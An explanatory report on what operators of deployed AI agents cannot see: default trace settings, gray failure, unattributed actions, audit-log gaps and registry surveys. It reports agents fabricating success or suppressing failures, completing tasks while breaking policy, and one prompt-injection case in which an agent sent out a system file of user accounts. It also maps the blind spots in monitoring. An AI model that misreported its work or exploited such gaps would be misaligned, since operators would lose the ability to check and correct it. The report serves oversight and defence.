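# Invisible behaviour in deployed AI agents: why it builds up and what practitioners say they cannot see

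## What a team can see of an agent it runs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, choosing and carrying out several steps towards a task, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer. Companies use agents to answer customers, submit expenses, write code and change records in live systems, often with no person approving each step. An agent's operator is the team responsible for it once real users or systems depend on it, whether or not that team built it. Operators know their agents mainly through the records that software writes while the agent works, and through checks on the results. Invisible behaviour is anything a deployed agent does that its operator could not describe and judge correctly from the records and checks in use. It may be harmless, and nobody needs to have hidden it. A refund for the wrong order can be invisible in this sense, as can a correct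 refund that the operator cannot confirm.

### The agent loop

At a workshop in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the harness, puts the user's request and standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command or a database query. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. A run is everything from the trigger to the last action.

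An agent's closing message doesn't show whether the work is good. In Bolin's example, the loop ends with "I added the architecture.md you asked for", whether or not the file is any good. The prompt also grows with every step, and when it gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted stand-in for the earlier conversation. From then on, the team running the agent can't read part of what the model works from.

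Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as having four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The environment is where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. The same agent has access to different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone, and the stakes are different too.

### Why operating differs from building

Builders test an agent on questions with known answers. In its guidance on such tests, Anthropic defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the result. Builders repeat each task several times because the model's output varies between runs.

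Customers write the inputs to a deployed agent, so its operator has no prepared list of right responses to check it against. The agent's permissions are live, so a refund it issues moves real money instead of going to a dummy account, as it would in a test. Its surroundings also change as the company revises its policies and suppliers update their software.

Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that agents break assumptions engineers rely on to run ordinary online services. The same input can lead to different behaviour, and many of an agent's actions on the outside world are irreversible. Agents work out their path as they go, so nobody can validate it in advance. Drawing on other researchers' studies, Steinder and Franke add that capable agents under pressure can fabricate success or suppress evidence of failure.

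### One refund and its records

Picture a shop with a refund agent, an invented case loosely modelled on one in Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, a review of research on monitoring and repairing agents. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The customer has bought two kettles from the shop, one last week for $89 and one four months ago for $129. It is the new one that is cracked. The shop refunds purchases up to 30 days old. The agent takes six steps:

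1. It reads the customer's message.
2. It queries the order database, which returns both orders.
3. It fetches the refund policy.
4. It decides that the request qualifies and picks an order.
5. It calls the payment system, which pays the money and returns the code 200, the web's standard signal for success.
6. It emails the customer that the refund is on its way.

At step 4 the agent picks the $129 order. Nothing crashes, and the customer gets a polite email.

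Engineers usually describe the records of an agent's activity in terms from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for them. In OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A log is a timestamped message from one component. A span records a single operation, with its timing and some descriptive fields, and a trace links the spans of one request into a path. An evaluation differs from these because it contains a verdict, from a person, a rule or another model, on whether the output or conduct was correct. OpenTelemetry provides fields for the name of the check, its score and a label such as "correct" or "incorrect".

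| Record | What it contains for this run | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | One more completed run, no errors | Which run it was, and whether the refund was right |
| Log | Payment request accepted at 10:21:04, code 200 | What led to the request |
| Span for step 5 | Name of the refund tool, call identifier, duration | Order number and amount, under default settings |
| Trace | Six steps in order, with the policy fetched before the payment | Why the agent picked the $129 order |
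| Evaluation of the email | "Pass" for tone and clarity | Everything the check does not test |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name and the call's identifier on the span, but deliberately leaves out the arguments and result unless the operator turns them on. Instructions, user messages and model outputs are also off by default. The reasons are sensible, since this material is often bulky and private, and keeping it takes up storage and raises questions about regulation and who may read it. For production systems where those concerns apply, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting a reference to it on the span.

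OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows two traces of an agent looking up the weather in Paris. With content capture off, the trace includes a call to a tool named "get_weather" but not the city or the forecast. With capture on, "Paris" and "rainy, 57°F" appear in the messages attached to the model calls before and after the tool call, but the tool's own span does not change. An engineer who looked only at the shop's refund span could therefore miss the order number even with capture on. These conventions have the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now directs readers to a separate repository, so the defaults may change.

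Code 200 means only that the payment system accepted the request and carried it out. The system has no information about which kettle was cracked. Wang and colleagues give two more made-up examples. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. In the other, a reimbursement agent classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. Every call in both runs can return success, because the tools did what the agent requested.

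### Four conditions for visibility

For the shop to see what its agent did, four things have to hold at once.

1. The action is on record, in enough detail to reconstruct it. A span with no order number fails here.
2. The operator can attribute the action, which means linking it to the agent that took it, the person or system that set it going, and the authority it used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name, identifier, version and conversation, but none for the person whose authority the agent used.
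3. Someone notices what the record shows, either by reading it or because a check raises an alert that reaches a person.
4. Whoever or whatever judges the action uses a current expectation. If the shop cuts its refund window to 14 days and the automatic check still tests for 30, a refund on day 20 passes.

If any one of these conditions fails, the team can't see the conduct, and each failure needs a different fix. More detailed logs don't help a team that never reads them. They may make matters worse, because turning on full content capture fixes the first condition but makes the third harder to meet by giving people far more to read.

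### Three hard cases

Suppose the shop does capture everything, and the $129 refund sits in a log with enough detail for an engineer to describe it, but nobody opens the log. The refund is still invisible until somebody looks, because the definition of invisible behaviour refers to records and checks in use, and a log that no person reads and no check scans is not in use. This can't mean that a person must read every run, or nearly everything a busy agent does would count as invisible. The sensible test is whether a wrong refund would have triggered something that reached a person, such as an alert. A rule that compares each refund with the order date passes this test even if nobody reads the logs. Reviewing one run in a hundred does not pass, because it leaves the other 99 unseen, though it gives a fair estimate of how often refunds go wrong. An unread log is still worth having because the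 shop can recover the facts when an auditor asks.

A correct result reached by a forbidden route is harder to detect, because the operator may believe it has checked. An agent might refund the $129 order by mistake, reverse the payment and then refund the $89 one. Wang and colleagues tested this situation with 32 tasks, each run three times, and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. Every change to an order left a permanent audit entry. Without intervention, 25% of runs ended in the right state. That rose to 99% when the agent learned after finishing that it had failed and tried again. But the share of runs that avoided unsafe operations along the way stayed at 50%, and rose to 87.5% only when a monitor could interrupt the agent mid-run. Because the researchers planted the faults, these figures measure what an end-state check misses, not how often agents stray unprompted.

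Agents do break rules unprompted, at least in simulations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes while breaking policy. It reviewed all 32 such cases flagged for GPT-5, a 2025 model, in an airline customer-service test and confirmed 30. In some, the agent had offered compensation that the policy did not permit; in others, it had misstated the cancellation rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for procedural violations in runs with a perfect outcome score, and some of those it found are minor. Sending the user text and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbade, accounted for 449 of 723 violations in one set of runs with Claude. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic itself when it was supposed to use a calculator tool. How much a violation matters depends on why the rule was there, but an operator who checks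 only outcomes cannot see any of them.

A team can also see the reasons the agent gives. At step 4, it might write that the order falls within the 30-day window. That explanation is itself model output, and it may not describe what produced the choice. Operators often don't have the full text of the reasoning either. In Bolin's account of Codex, it comes back as a readable summary plus an encrypted block. For most refunds this matters little, because the shop can check the order date against the policy. It matters when the rule depends on the reason for the refund. A shop might allow goodwill refunds for loyal customers but forbid them as a response to threats of a bad review. Two runs could then contain identical tool calls, one permitted and the other not, and the operator could be unable to tell which was permitted because only the agent's own account would distinguish them.

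### Gray failure

Engineers met a form of this problem well before agents. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to describe faults that hurt users while the monitoring reports health. Many systems send a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that they are running. If the part that handles requests is stuck and the part that sends heartbeats is not, the failure detector sees a healthy system and the customer sees a dead one. In one type of incident, virtual machines lost their outside network connection, for instance because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats travelled by a local route that still worked, so no recovery began until a user complained. (Steinder and Franke credit ordinary services with reporting their status faithfully, which looks generous in this light.)

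Huang and colleagues call the underlying trait differential observability. A system suffers gray failure when at least one of its users observes that it is unhealthy while its own observer, the part that watches for faults, observes that it is healthy. Their evidence is first-hand experience at one company, without a count of incidents, but the definition is exact enough to give four cases:

| | User sees no problem | User sees a problem |
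|---|---|---|
| **Detector sees no problem** | Working well, or a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| **Detector sees a problem** | Early warning, time to repair | Open failure, repair follows |

Faults often move through these cases over time. A memory leak starts as a minor hidden fault, then slows the service for users while the detector still reports health, and finally brings the system down, when the detector reports the failure too. Huang and colleagues propose measuring something closer to what users experience, such as network traffic inside the virtual machine, though they think closing the gap completely is impractical. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to compare each refund with the item that comes back to the warehouse.

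The refund fits the scheme badly because the customer, who received $129 for an $89 kettle, has no reason to complain. Neither the customer nor the detector reports a problem, so the run belongs in the top left of the table, where Huang and colleagues find at most a minor fault. Yet the shop has lost $40 and broken its own policy. If the agent had instead refused a valid claim, the customer would have complained while the dashboard stayed green, which is ordinary gray failure. Cloud engineers could count on unhappy users to report, sooner or later, what their detectors missed. An agent's mistakes can go unreported because the people affected gain from them or never learn that an agent acted.

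## Actions that leave no record

When nobody complains about an agent's mistake, the operator can find it only if a record exists. Most tracing software for agents runs inside the harness (also called the framework), but many of an agent's effects happen elsewhere, in a script it starts, on a database server or on a supplier's machines.

### Where the trace stops

Suppose the shop also has a coding agent that publishes changes to its website, and an engineer asks it to put a new returns page live. The agent makes one tool call, a shell command that runs the shop's deployment script. The script copies the page to the web server and starts a second program, a migration tool, which updates the database by running the change files in a folder. One file, left over from a test, deletes the table that holds last year's returns. The script restarts the site and exits with code 0, which means success.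 The agent correctly reports that the page is live.

A framework usually traces a tool call by wrapping the function that carries it out. The wrapper times the function and writes a span, which records the tool's name, the duration and any error. Suppose an agent uses a shell tool to run a deployment script, and the script starts a migration tool that changes a database table. The script and the migration tool are separate programs without the wrapper, so the trace shows only one successful 40-second call to a tool named "shell". Content capture would add the command and whatever the script printed. If the script printed only "Deployment complete", the trace would still not mention the table.

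Operating-system monitoring records which programs start, which files they open and which machines they connect to, whatever framework the agent uses. In this case, it would show the script starting the migration tool, and the tool opening the leftover file and connecting to the database. But the monitoring has no access to the engineer's request, so a planned clean-up and an accident look the same. The deletion happens on the database server, which records the command in its own log only if somebody has turned on command logging.

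| Place | What happens there | Record available | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The model requests the shell command | One successful tool call | Everything the script did |
| Agent's machine | The migration tool opens the leftover file | Programs, files and connections | The engineer's request, and the effect on the database |
| Database server | The table disappears | The delete command, if logging is on | Which agent set it off, and why |

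Adding spans to the deployment script would help, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add them by hand for tools that automatic tracing misses. But coding agents also write new scripts during a run and execute them immediately, before anyone has added spans.

### Joining the two views

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a monitor that collects both kinds of evidence and joins them, with no change to the agent's code. It relies on eBPF, a feature that lets engineers run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight works in four steps:

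1. A probe on encryption libraries such as OpenSSL copies the agent's exchanges with the model in plain text.
2. Other probes record the processes that start, the files they open and the connections they make. A filter follows the family tree of processes that descend from the agent and drops events from everything else on the machine.
3. A matching program links the two streams. It uses descent (which process started which), timing (system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response) and content (a filename, address or command in the response that turns up again in a system event).
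4. A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, reads the joined record and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

In the shop's case, AgentSight would match the command in the model's response to the start of the script, then trace the migration tool as a descendant process. A reviewer could then ask why a request for a new returns page led to a file that deletes returns. AgentSight still wouldn't record the deletion, because that happens on the database server. If the agent had asked a remote build server to run the script, AgentSight would lose track of the activity earlier, since processes there don't descend from the agent.

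Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases of their own. In the first, they told a coding agent to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read a system file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated goal. In the second case, a research agent kept calling a web search with wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop and its cause. The third case followed six coding agents working on one project, with 3,153 events after merging. Some were blocked while others held locks on files, and they retried many times.

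To measure the monitor's overhead, the researchers ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with the monitor and three times each without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

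The average is 2.9%, hence the paper's headline figure of under 3%. The separate figures are rough because each cell has three runs and the model's response times vary, but a delay of a few seconds would rarely deter an operator. The timings don't show what it costs to run the second model, which processes the records separately from the agent.

There is less evidence on detection. Three successes don't show how often the monitor misses problems or how often it raises false alarms over weeks of ordinary work, and the false-alarm rate would decide whether a team kept it switched on. Zheng and colleagues also write that their signals "definitively establish causal relationships". That is too strong a claim for signals based on timing and matching text, since two events half a second apart can be unrelated.

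Few other systems combine observation from outside the agent framework with detailed context from inside it. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 16 research approaches to agent logging and found that most record from inside the framework. They name four that observe from outside, at tools, gateways or system boundaries, and two that combine both.

### Settings that thin the record

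Even when the framework can record a step, how much is recorded depends on the settings. OpenTelemetry leaves out content by default, and this default carries over into products. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* says that the Copilot assistant in the code editor VS Code exports model names, token counts and durations, but no prompts or tool arguments until someone changes a setting. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions' new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026 and that content capture was still opt-in.

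Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can leave different records of the same job depending on where an employee starts it. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends no events until an administrator enters the address of a collector, the server that receives them. After that, current versions send only metadata unless the company also deploys a content policy to its computers. The policy covers sessions started in the desktop app, but sessions from the web or a phone and scheduled tasks in the cloud still send only metadata.

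Sampling discards whole traces to save storage. If a system keeps one trace in 100 at random, the trace of a single bad deployment has a 1% chance of being kept, and the fault would have to occur 69 times before the chance of having at least one example reached 50%. This is worse than reviewing one run in 100, because the other 99 records are no longer available to check later. Some systems wait until a run ends and keep every trace that contains an error. This preserves records of crashes, but it wouldn't protect the record of the shop's deployment, in which every step returned success. However, OpenTelemetry recommends that teams storing message content separately upload it whether or not the span is sampled.

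Truncation cuts long values short. OpenTelemetry permits it for messages and notes that their content can exceed what storage systems accept. If the deployment script prints 2,000 lines and the deleted table appears near the end of the output, the deployment will look normal in a record that keeps only the first 200 lines.

Retention matters most for mistakes that take a long time to surface. If the shop's accountants open last year's returns only at the end of the quarter, they may discover the loss after the agent's transcript has expired. Anthropic's limits, set out in Anthropic's *Visibility*, Anthropic's *Access audit logs* and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, differ widely by type of record:

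| Record | How far back it goes |
|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts on the user's own computer | 30 days by default |
| Audit-log export (identifiers of chats, without titles or content) | 180 days |
| Activity feed in the Compliance API, a service from which companies retrieve records | Six years |
| Transcripts of local Cowork and Claude Code sessions in the Compliance API | The company's own limit, or six years if it sets none |
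| The same transcripts in organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | 30 days |

Smaller platforms may offer much less. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, audited Agentverse, a hosting platform whose registry lists more than 36,000 agents. Operators had to request the latest logs repeatedly, couldn't search them, and had no history beyond a rolling window. Older logs were lost unless the operator had already copied them elsewhere.

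When agents run locally, their records can also be hard for an employer to get. Claude Code stores its transcripts in plain text on the employee's disk. Enterprise customers can retrieve copies through the Compliance API, but a company without that service has to get them from the computer before they expire. Anthropic also sells Cowork on individual plans, and if an employee uses a personal subscription for work, the employer's administrators cannot retrieve the session.

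### Products outside the audit log

Companies use audit logs to prove who did what, both in security investigations and in court. New agent products have sometimes reached customers before audit logs covered them. In March 2026, when Cowork was a research preview, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Administrators could stream OpenTelemetry events, but Anthropic said these did not replace audit logging. Although Cowork was on by default, Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to enable it for regulated work.

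Companies also had no view of Cowork's activity at the operating-system level. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is isolated to protect the user's real one. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explained that this isolation also kept out the security tools companies use to monitor their machines.

Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers that provides a transcript of each session's prompts, responses and tool activity, tied to a verified user. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* listed Cowork sessions as captured. The Compliance API beta excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. A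 company can also run its own security sensor inside the virtual machine, in beta on macOS and Windows, but not for sessions in the cloud. The transcripts still record only what passes between the model and its tools. If Cowork ran the shop's deployment script, the transcript would stop where the framework trace does, and the company itself would have to match it with the sensor's data.

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches and summarises a company's files on a user's behalf, and its audit log is supposed to show which files it opened, but sometimes didn't. On 4 July 2025, while testing a product that depended on the log, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio noticed that Copilot had summarised files the log did not show. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman reported the fault at once. On 2 August Microsoft promised a full fix for 17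 August, and on 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers. It rated the fault "important", one level too low for it to issue a public vulnerability number. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity, another security firm, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

The fix appears to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the kind of request that had exposed the gap and found the files listed in the audit record. The fix doesn't restore entries missing from older logs. Pistachio bases its view that any customer's earlier log is "probably wrong" on how easily the fault arose, not on a count of affected companies. Still, an investigator looking into a leak from before 18 August 2025 can't treat a missing entry as evidence that Copilot never opened a file.

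A second Microsoft case shows that a repair may not last. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examined Microsoft's tool for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the tool logged every administrative change. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. They found no entries for changing the agent's authentication, changing its conversation logging, sharing it or publishing it. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by 5 October 2025. When the researchers retested that November, the entries for authentication and conversation logging were unreliable again, so someone could have turned off an agent's conversation logging without the change appearing in the log. In March 2026 Datadog still found entries missing, but Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault.

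Datadog sells monitoring and Pistachio sells security products, so both gain from publicising such gaps. But Microsoft accepted both original reports and changed its systems. Any operator can also copy Datadog's method by performing a known action, waiting, and checking that the expected entry appears. A single check at launch isn't enough, because two of the four entries soon failed again.

### Reasons to record less

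Full capture gives a company a second copy of some of its most sensitive material. A customer's address in a message to the refund agent ends up in the trace, and so does a password that an engineer pastes into a request. Turning off content capture doesn't remove the risk entirely. Anthropic warns that error messages can repeat part of the request that caused them. Unlike most tools, AgentSight reads traffic that the agent has encrypted, so whoever controls the monitor can read every prompt.

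Some companies choose the option described in Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, under which Anthropic doesn't store Claude Code prompts and responses after it returns the reply, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. The Compliance API leaves those sessions out, so a company that wants an audit trail has to make its own.

Better records can also create legal work. According to the law firm Redgrave, cited by Office 365 for IT Pros, if a log shows that Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit may demand them, even if Copilot only opened them briefly during a search. But Pistachio points out that companies subject to HIPAA may rely on the audit log to meet some of the law's required safeguards.

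The storage a trace needs grows faster than the number of steps in the run. Each model call includes the conversation so far, so a trace that stores the full input every time stores the early messages repeatedly. If each call adds one page of text, a run with 100 calls produces 100 pages of new material, but the trace holds 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pages. Storing each message once and pointing to it avoids most of this duplication but makes the system more complicated.

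For many agents, recording a few well-chosen fields would be enough. To check the $129 refund, the shop needs the order number, the amount and the version of the policy that the agent read. The payment system already holds the amount and a reference to the order, so copying them to the span exposes little. For the deployment, logging only the database commands that delete or alter tables would have shown which table was lost. Such commands are rare in normal operation and seldom contain customer data.

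## Actions that cannot be traced to an agent or a person

Suppose the shop now logs every database command that changes an order. A customer calls to ask why a parcel never came, and an engineer finds this line: 14:02:11, account "svc-agents", order 5521, status changed from "paid" to "cancelled". The line is a complete record of the database change, but three agents log in as "svc-agents", so the engineer doesn't know which of them cancelled the order or for whom.

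The shop has logged the action but can't attribute it to an agent, a person and an authority. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also lists the environment where the agent ran and the policies in force there. These details help when test and live copies of an agent share a name. Without attribution, the shop can't switch off only the agent responsible, because disabling the shared account would stop all three agents.

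### Three agents behind one account

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. The shop's refund agent, a stock agent that cancels orders for sold-out items and a fraud agent that cancels suspicious ones all use "svc-agents", because the account already existed and had the right permissions. At 14:02 all three were running, and two employees, Ana and Ben, were both giving the refund agent work. Each further identifier on the log line would narrow things down:

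| Identifier | Value | What the engineer learns | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | svc-agents | One of three agents cancelled the order | Which agent |
| Agent | refund-agent | It was the refund agent | Whether it was working for Ana or Ben |
| Person | Ana | Ana set it going | Which of Ana's two requests it was carrying out |
| Delegation | D-118 | Ana's request was to cancel order 5512 | Why the agent swapped two digits |

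A delegation is a grant of authority for a piece of work. Its identifier stays the same across all the steps and tools the work involves, so in this case an investigator can use it to trace the mistake directly.

Giving each agent its own account would end the sharing, but it wouldn't separate Ana's work from Ben's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists both problems as causes of failed attribution. It adds a third, in which the agent has an identity but the company's systems don't link that identity to anyone accountable.

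Many agents act under a person's identity instead. If an engineer lets a coding agent use a personal access token, every later log attributes the agent's actions to the engineer, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out. This can be worse than a shared account, because an investigator who finds an engineer's name has little reason to look for an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can link to a task a human authorised. It argues that these calls are more dangerous than calls with no credential, because they pass every formal check.

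Running agents under shared service accounts or human identities seems to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, paid for by the identity company Aembit. Of those surveyed, 43% said their organisation used shared service accounts for agents, 31% said it let agents operate under human identities, and 68% said it couldn't clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) summarises a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or tokens. The 40% in the headline are organisations that have been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions at least once, so the figure doesn't measure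 how often this happens.

### Hand-offs between agents

Actions get harder to trace when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the refund agent doubts an $800 claim and asks the fraud agent to look into it, and the fraud agent freezes the customer's account. The fraud agent's log records the freeze but not the claim that led to it, which is in the refund agent's log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with an Agent A and an Agent B, where the log contains B's call to an outside service but not the fact that A started the task.

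In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues at IBM (2026) report this problem in their own system of six agents, which turn an engineer's request into a monitoring dashboard. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls, but each writes to its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Engineers can match the entries by time when the system is quiet, but if the shop's fraud agent handled 40 claims in the minute before the freeze, any of the 40 could be the one that led to it.

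A shared trace identifier removes the guesswork. *Backstitch* (2026) compares it to the tracking number on a parcel, which stays the same while independent depots handle the parcel. The standard format comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). A header called "traceparent" travels with each request and contains a 32-character identifier for the trace and a 16-character identifier for the step that made the request. In the shop it would work like this:

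1. When the claim arrives, the refund agent's tracing software creates a trace identifier.
2. The refund agent's request to the fraud agent carries the header, with the trace identifier and the identifier of the refund agent's current span.
3. The fraud agent's software puts the same trace identifier on its own spans and records the refund agent's span as their parent.
4. An engineer searches both logs for the trace identifier, and the parent links put the steps in order.

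Each agent can keep writing its own log, but every link in the chain has to pass on the header. The IBM agents send each other tasks through the A2A protocol, and Siddharth and colleagues write that passing the trace context over it would let engineers follow a request directly. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on tracking what agents cost, makes a similar point about MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools.

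Sampling can also leave gaps in a trace. If the refund agent and the fraud agent each keep one trace in 100 and choose independently, only one trace in 10,000 will have records from both. The header includes a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the trace, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation that the receiver can ignore.

### Why a trace can't replace a delegation

A trace links events by cause and effect, so it may not match what any one person authorised. If Ana asks the refund agent to clear ten old claims, it may work on them in parallel, retry some an hour later and leave a dozen unconnected traces, all under one delegation. One trace can also contain work under several delegations, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) puts both a trace identifier and a delegation identifier on each event.

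*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that an investigator cannot, in general, work out the delegation afterwards from ordinary logs. In one example, an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each step has its own trace. The steps look like one job when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool and five when grouped by trace.

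For the proof, let E be the events, C the causal links between them, A their attributes (such as actor, action and time) and R the assignment of events to delegations. An ordinary log preserves only

F(E, C, A, R) = (E, C, A).

R has dropped out. Any two assignments therefore produce the same log, and nobody can work backwards to the true one. With five events and two delegations that each cover at least one event, 2⁵ − 2 = 30 assignments fit. (A six-event example elsewhere in the paper misfires, because its two supposedly different groupings are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on it.)

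This result is limited because the proof assumes that nothing in the log identifies the delegation, while real logs often contain clues, such as a ticket number in a file name. To test the usual methods, Mishra and Sharad simulated three workflows and measured recall, the share of a delegation's actions that a method places in that delegation's group. Grouping by trace had a median recall of 0.06 when agents read from several tools in parallel and 0.04 when they retried often. Recall reached 1 when agents started other agents, but only because each of those jobs happened to produce a single connected trace in the simulation.

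Grouping by time had a median recall of 1 in all three workflows. This doesn't establish that it works well, because recall doesn't fall when a method lumps separate jobs together. Putting a whole day's actions in one group would also score 1. The researchers also chose their settings to provoke failures, so their figures show that grouping by trace can fail badly, but not how often it does in practice.

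They propose recording the delegation as the agent acts, at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway creates an identifier tied to a logged-in user and attaches it to every tool call. When one agent passes part of its authority to another, the new delegation links to the old one. If the context is missing, the gateway writes "unknown", so nobody mistakes missing data for an action that was never delegated. In a small test, this added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The gateway can't record calls that go around it, so if the shop's deployment script connects straight to the database, its actions remain unattributed.

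### Agents that nobody has listed

These identifiers don't help with an agent the shop doesn't know it has. A marketing employee might build an agent that adjusts prices overnight, then move to another job. The agent keeps running with the employee's access, and nobody reads its records because nobody knows they exist.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a survey for Token Security, found that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

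The alliance uses "retirement debt" to mean the buildup of agents that have outlived their purpose but kept their permissions and credentials. A forgotten agent can be a risk even if it does nothing, because anyone who finds its key can still use it to open the database. The announcement predicts that this debt will keep growing, but a single survey can't show that.

Few companies keep a current registry, or list, of their agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026) announced a survey for Strata Identity in which 21% said they had a registry that updates in real time. According to the full answers in Cloud Security Alliance's guide, another 32% had records that weren't real-time, so just over half had some kind of registry. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% didn't know.

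In the same survey, only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% couldn't at all, and 16% were unsure. Yet 45% reported end-to-end session tracing, so some companies trace whole sessions and still can't attribute every action. This could be because their traces don't include delegations, or only because their tracing doesn't cover every environment.

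Ownership of agents is also patchy. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey for Zenity, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), a survey for Oasis Security, found that 78% of organisations had no policies for creating AI identities.

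### How much the surveys support

Each sponsor paid for its survey and wrote the questionnaire together with the alliance, whose analysts interpreted the answers. (Business Wire carries this disclosure for Oasis.) Every sponsor also sells a product for the problem it asked about:

| Sponsor | What it sells | Survey dates | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis Security | Management of non-human identities | August–September 2025 | 383 |
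| Strata Identity | Identity software for people and agents | September–October 2025 | 285 |
| Zenity | Security and governance for agents | September and November 2025 | 445 |
| Aembit | Access management for agents and other software | January 2026 | 228 |
| Token Security | Discovery and control of agents | January 2026 | 418 |

Vendor surveys have general weaknesses, and some of the claims here also go further than the survey answers support. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, said in the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement that scope violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". In the survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions and 8% said agents never do. Kliger seems to have counted everyone outside the 8%, including the 39% who reported neither. The 53% figure does not show that violations are routine either, because it includes any respondent whose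 agents exceeded their permissions even once.

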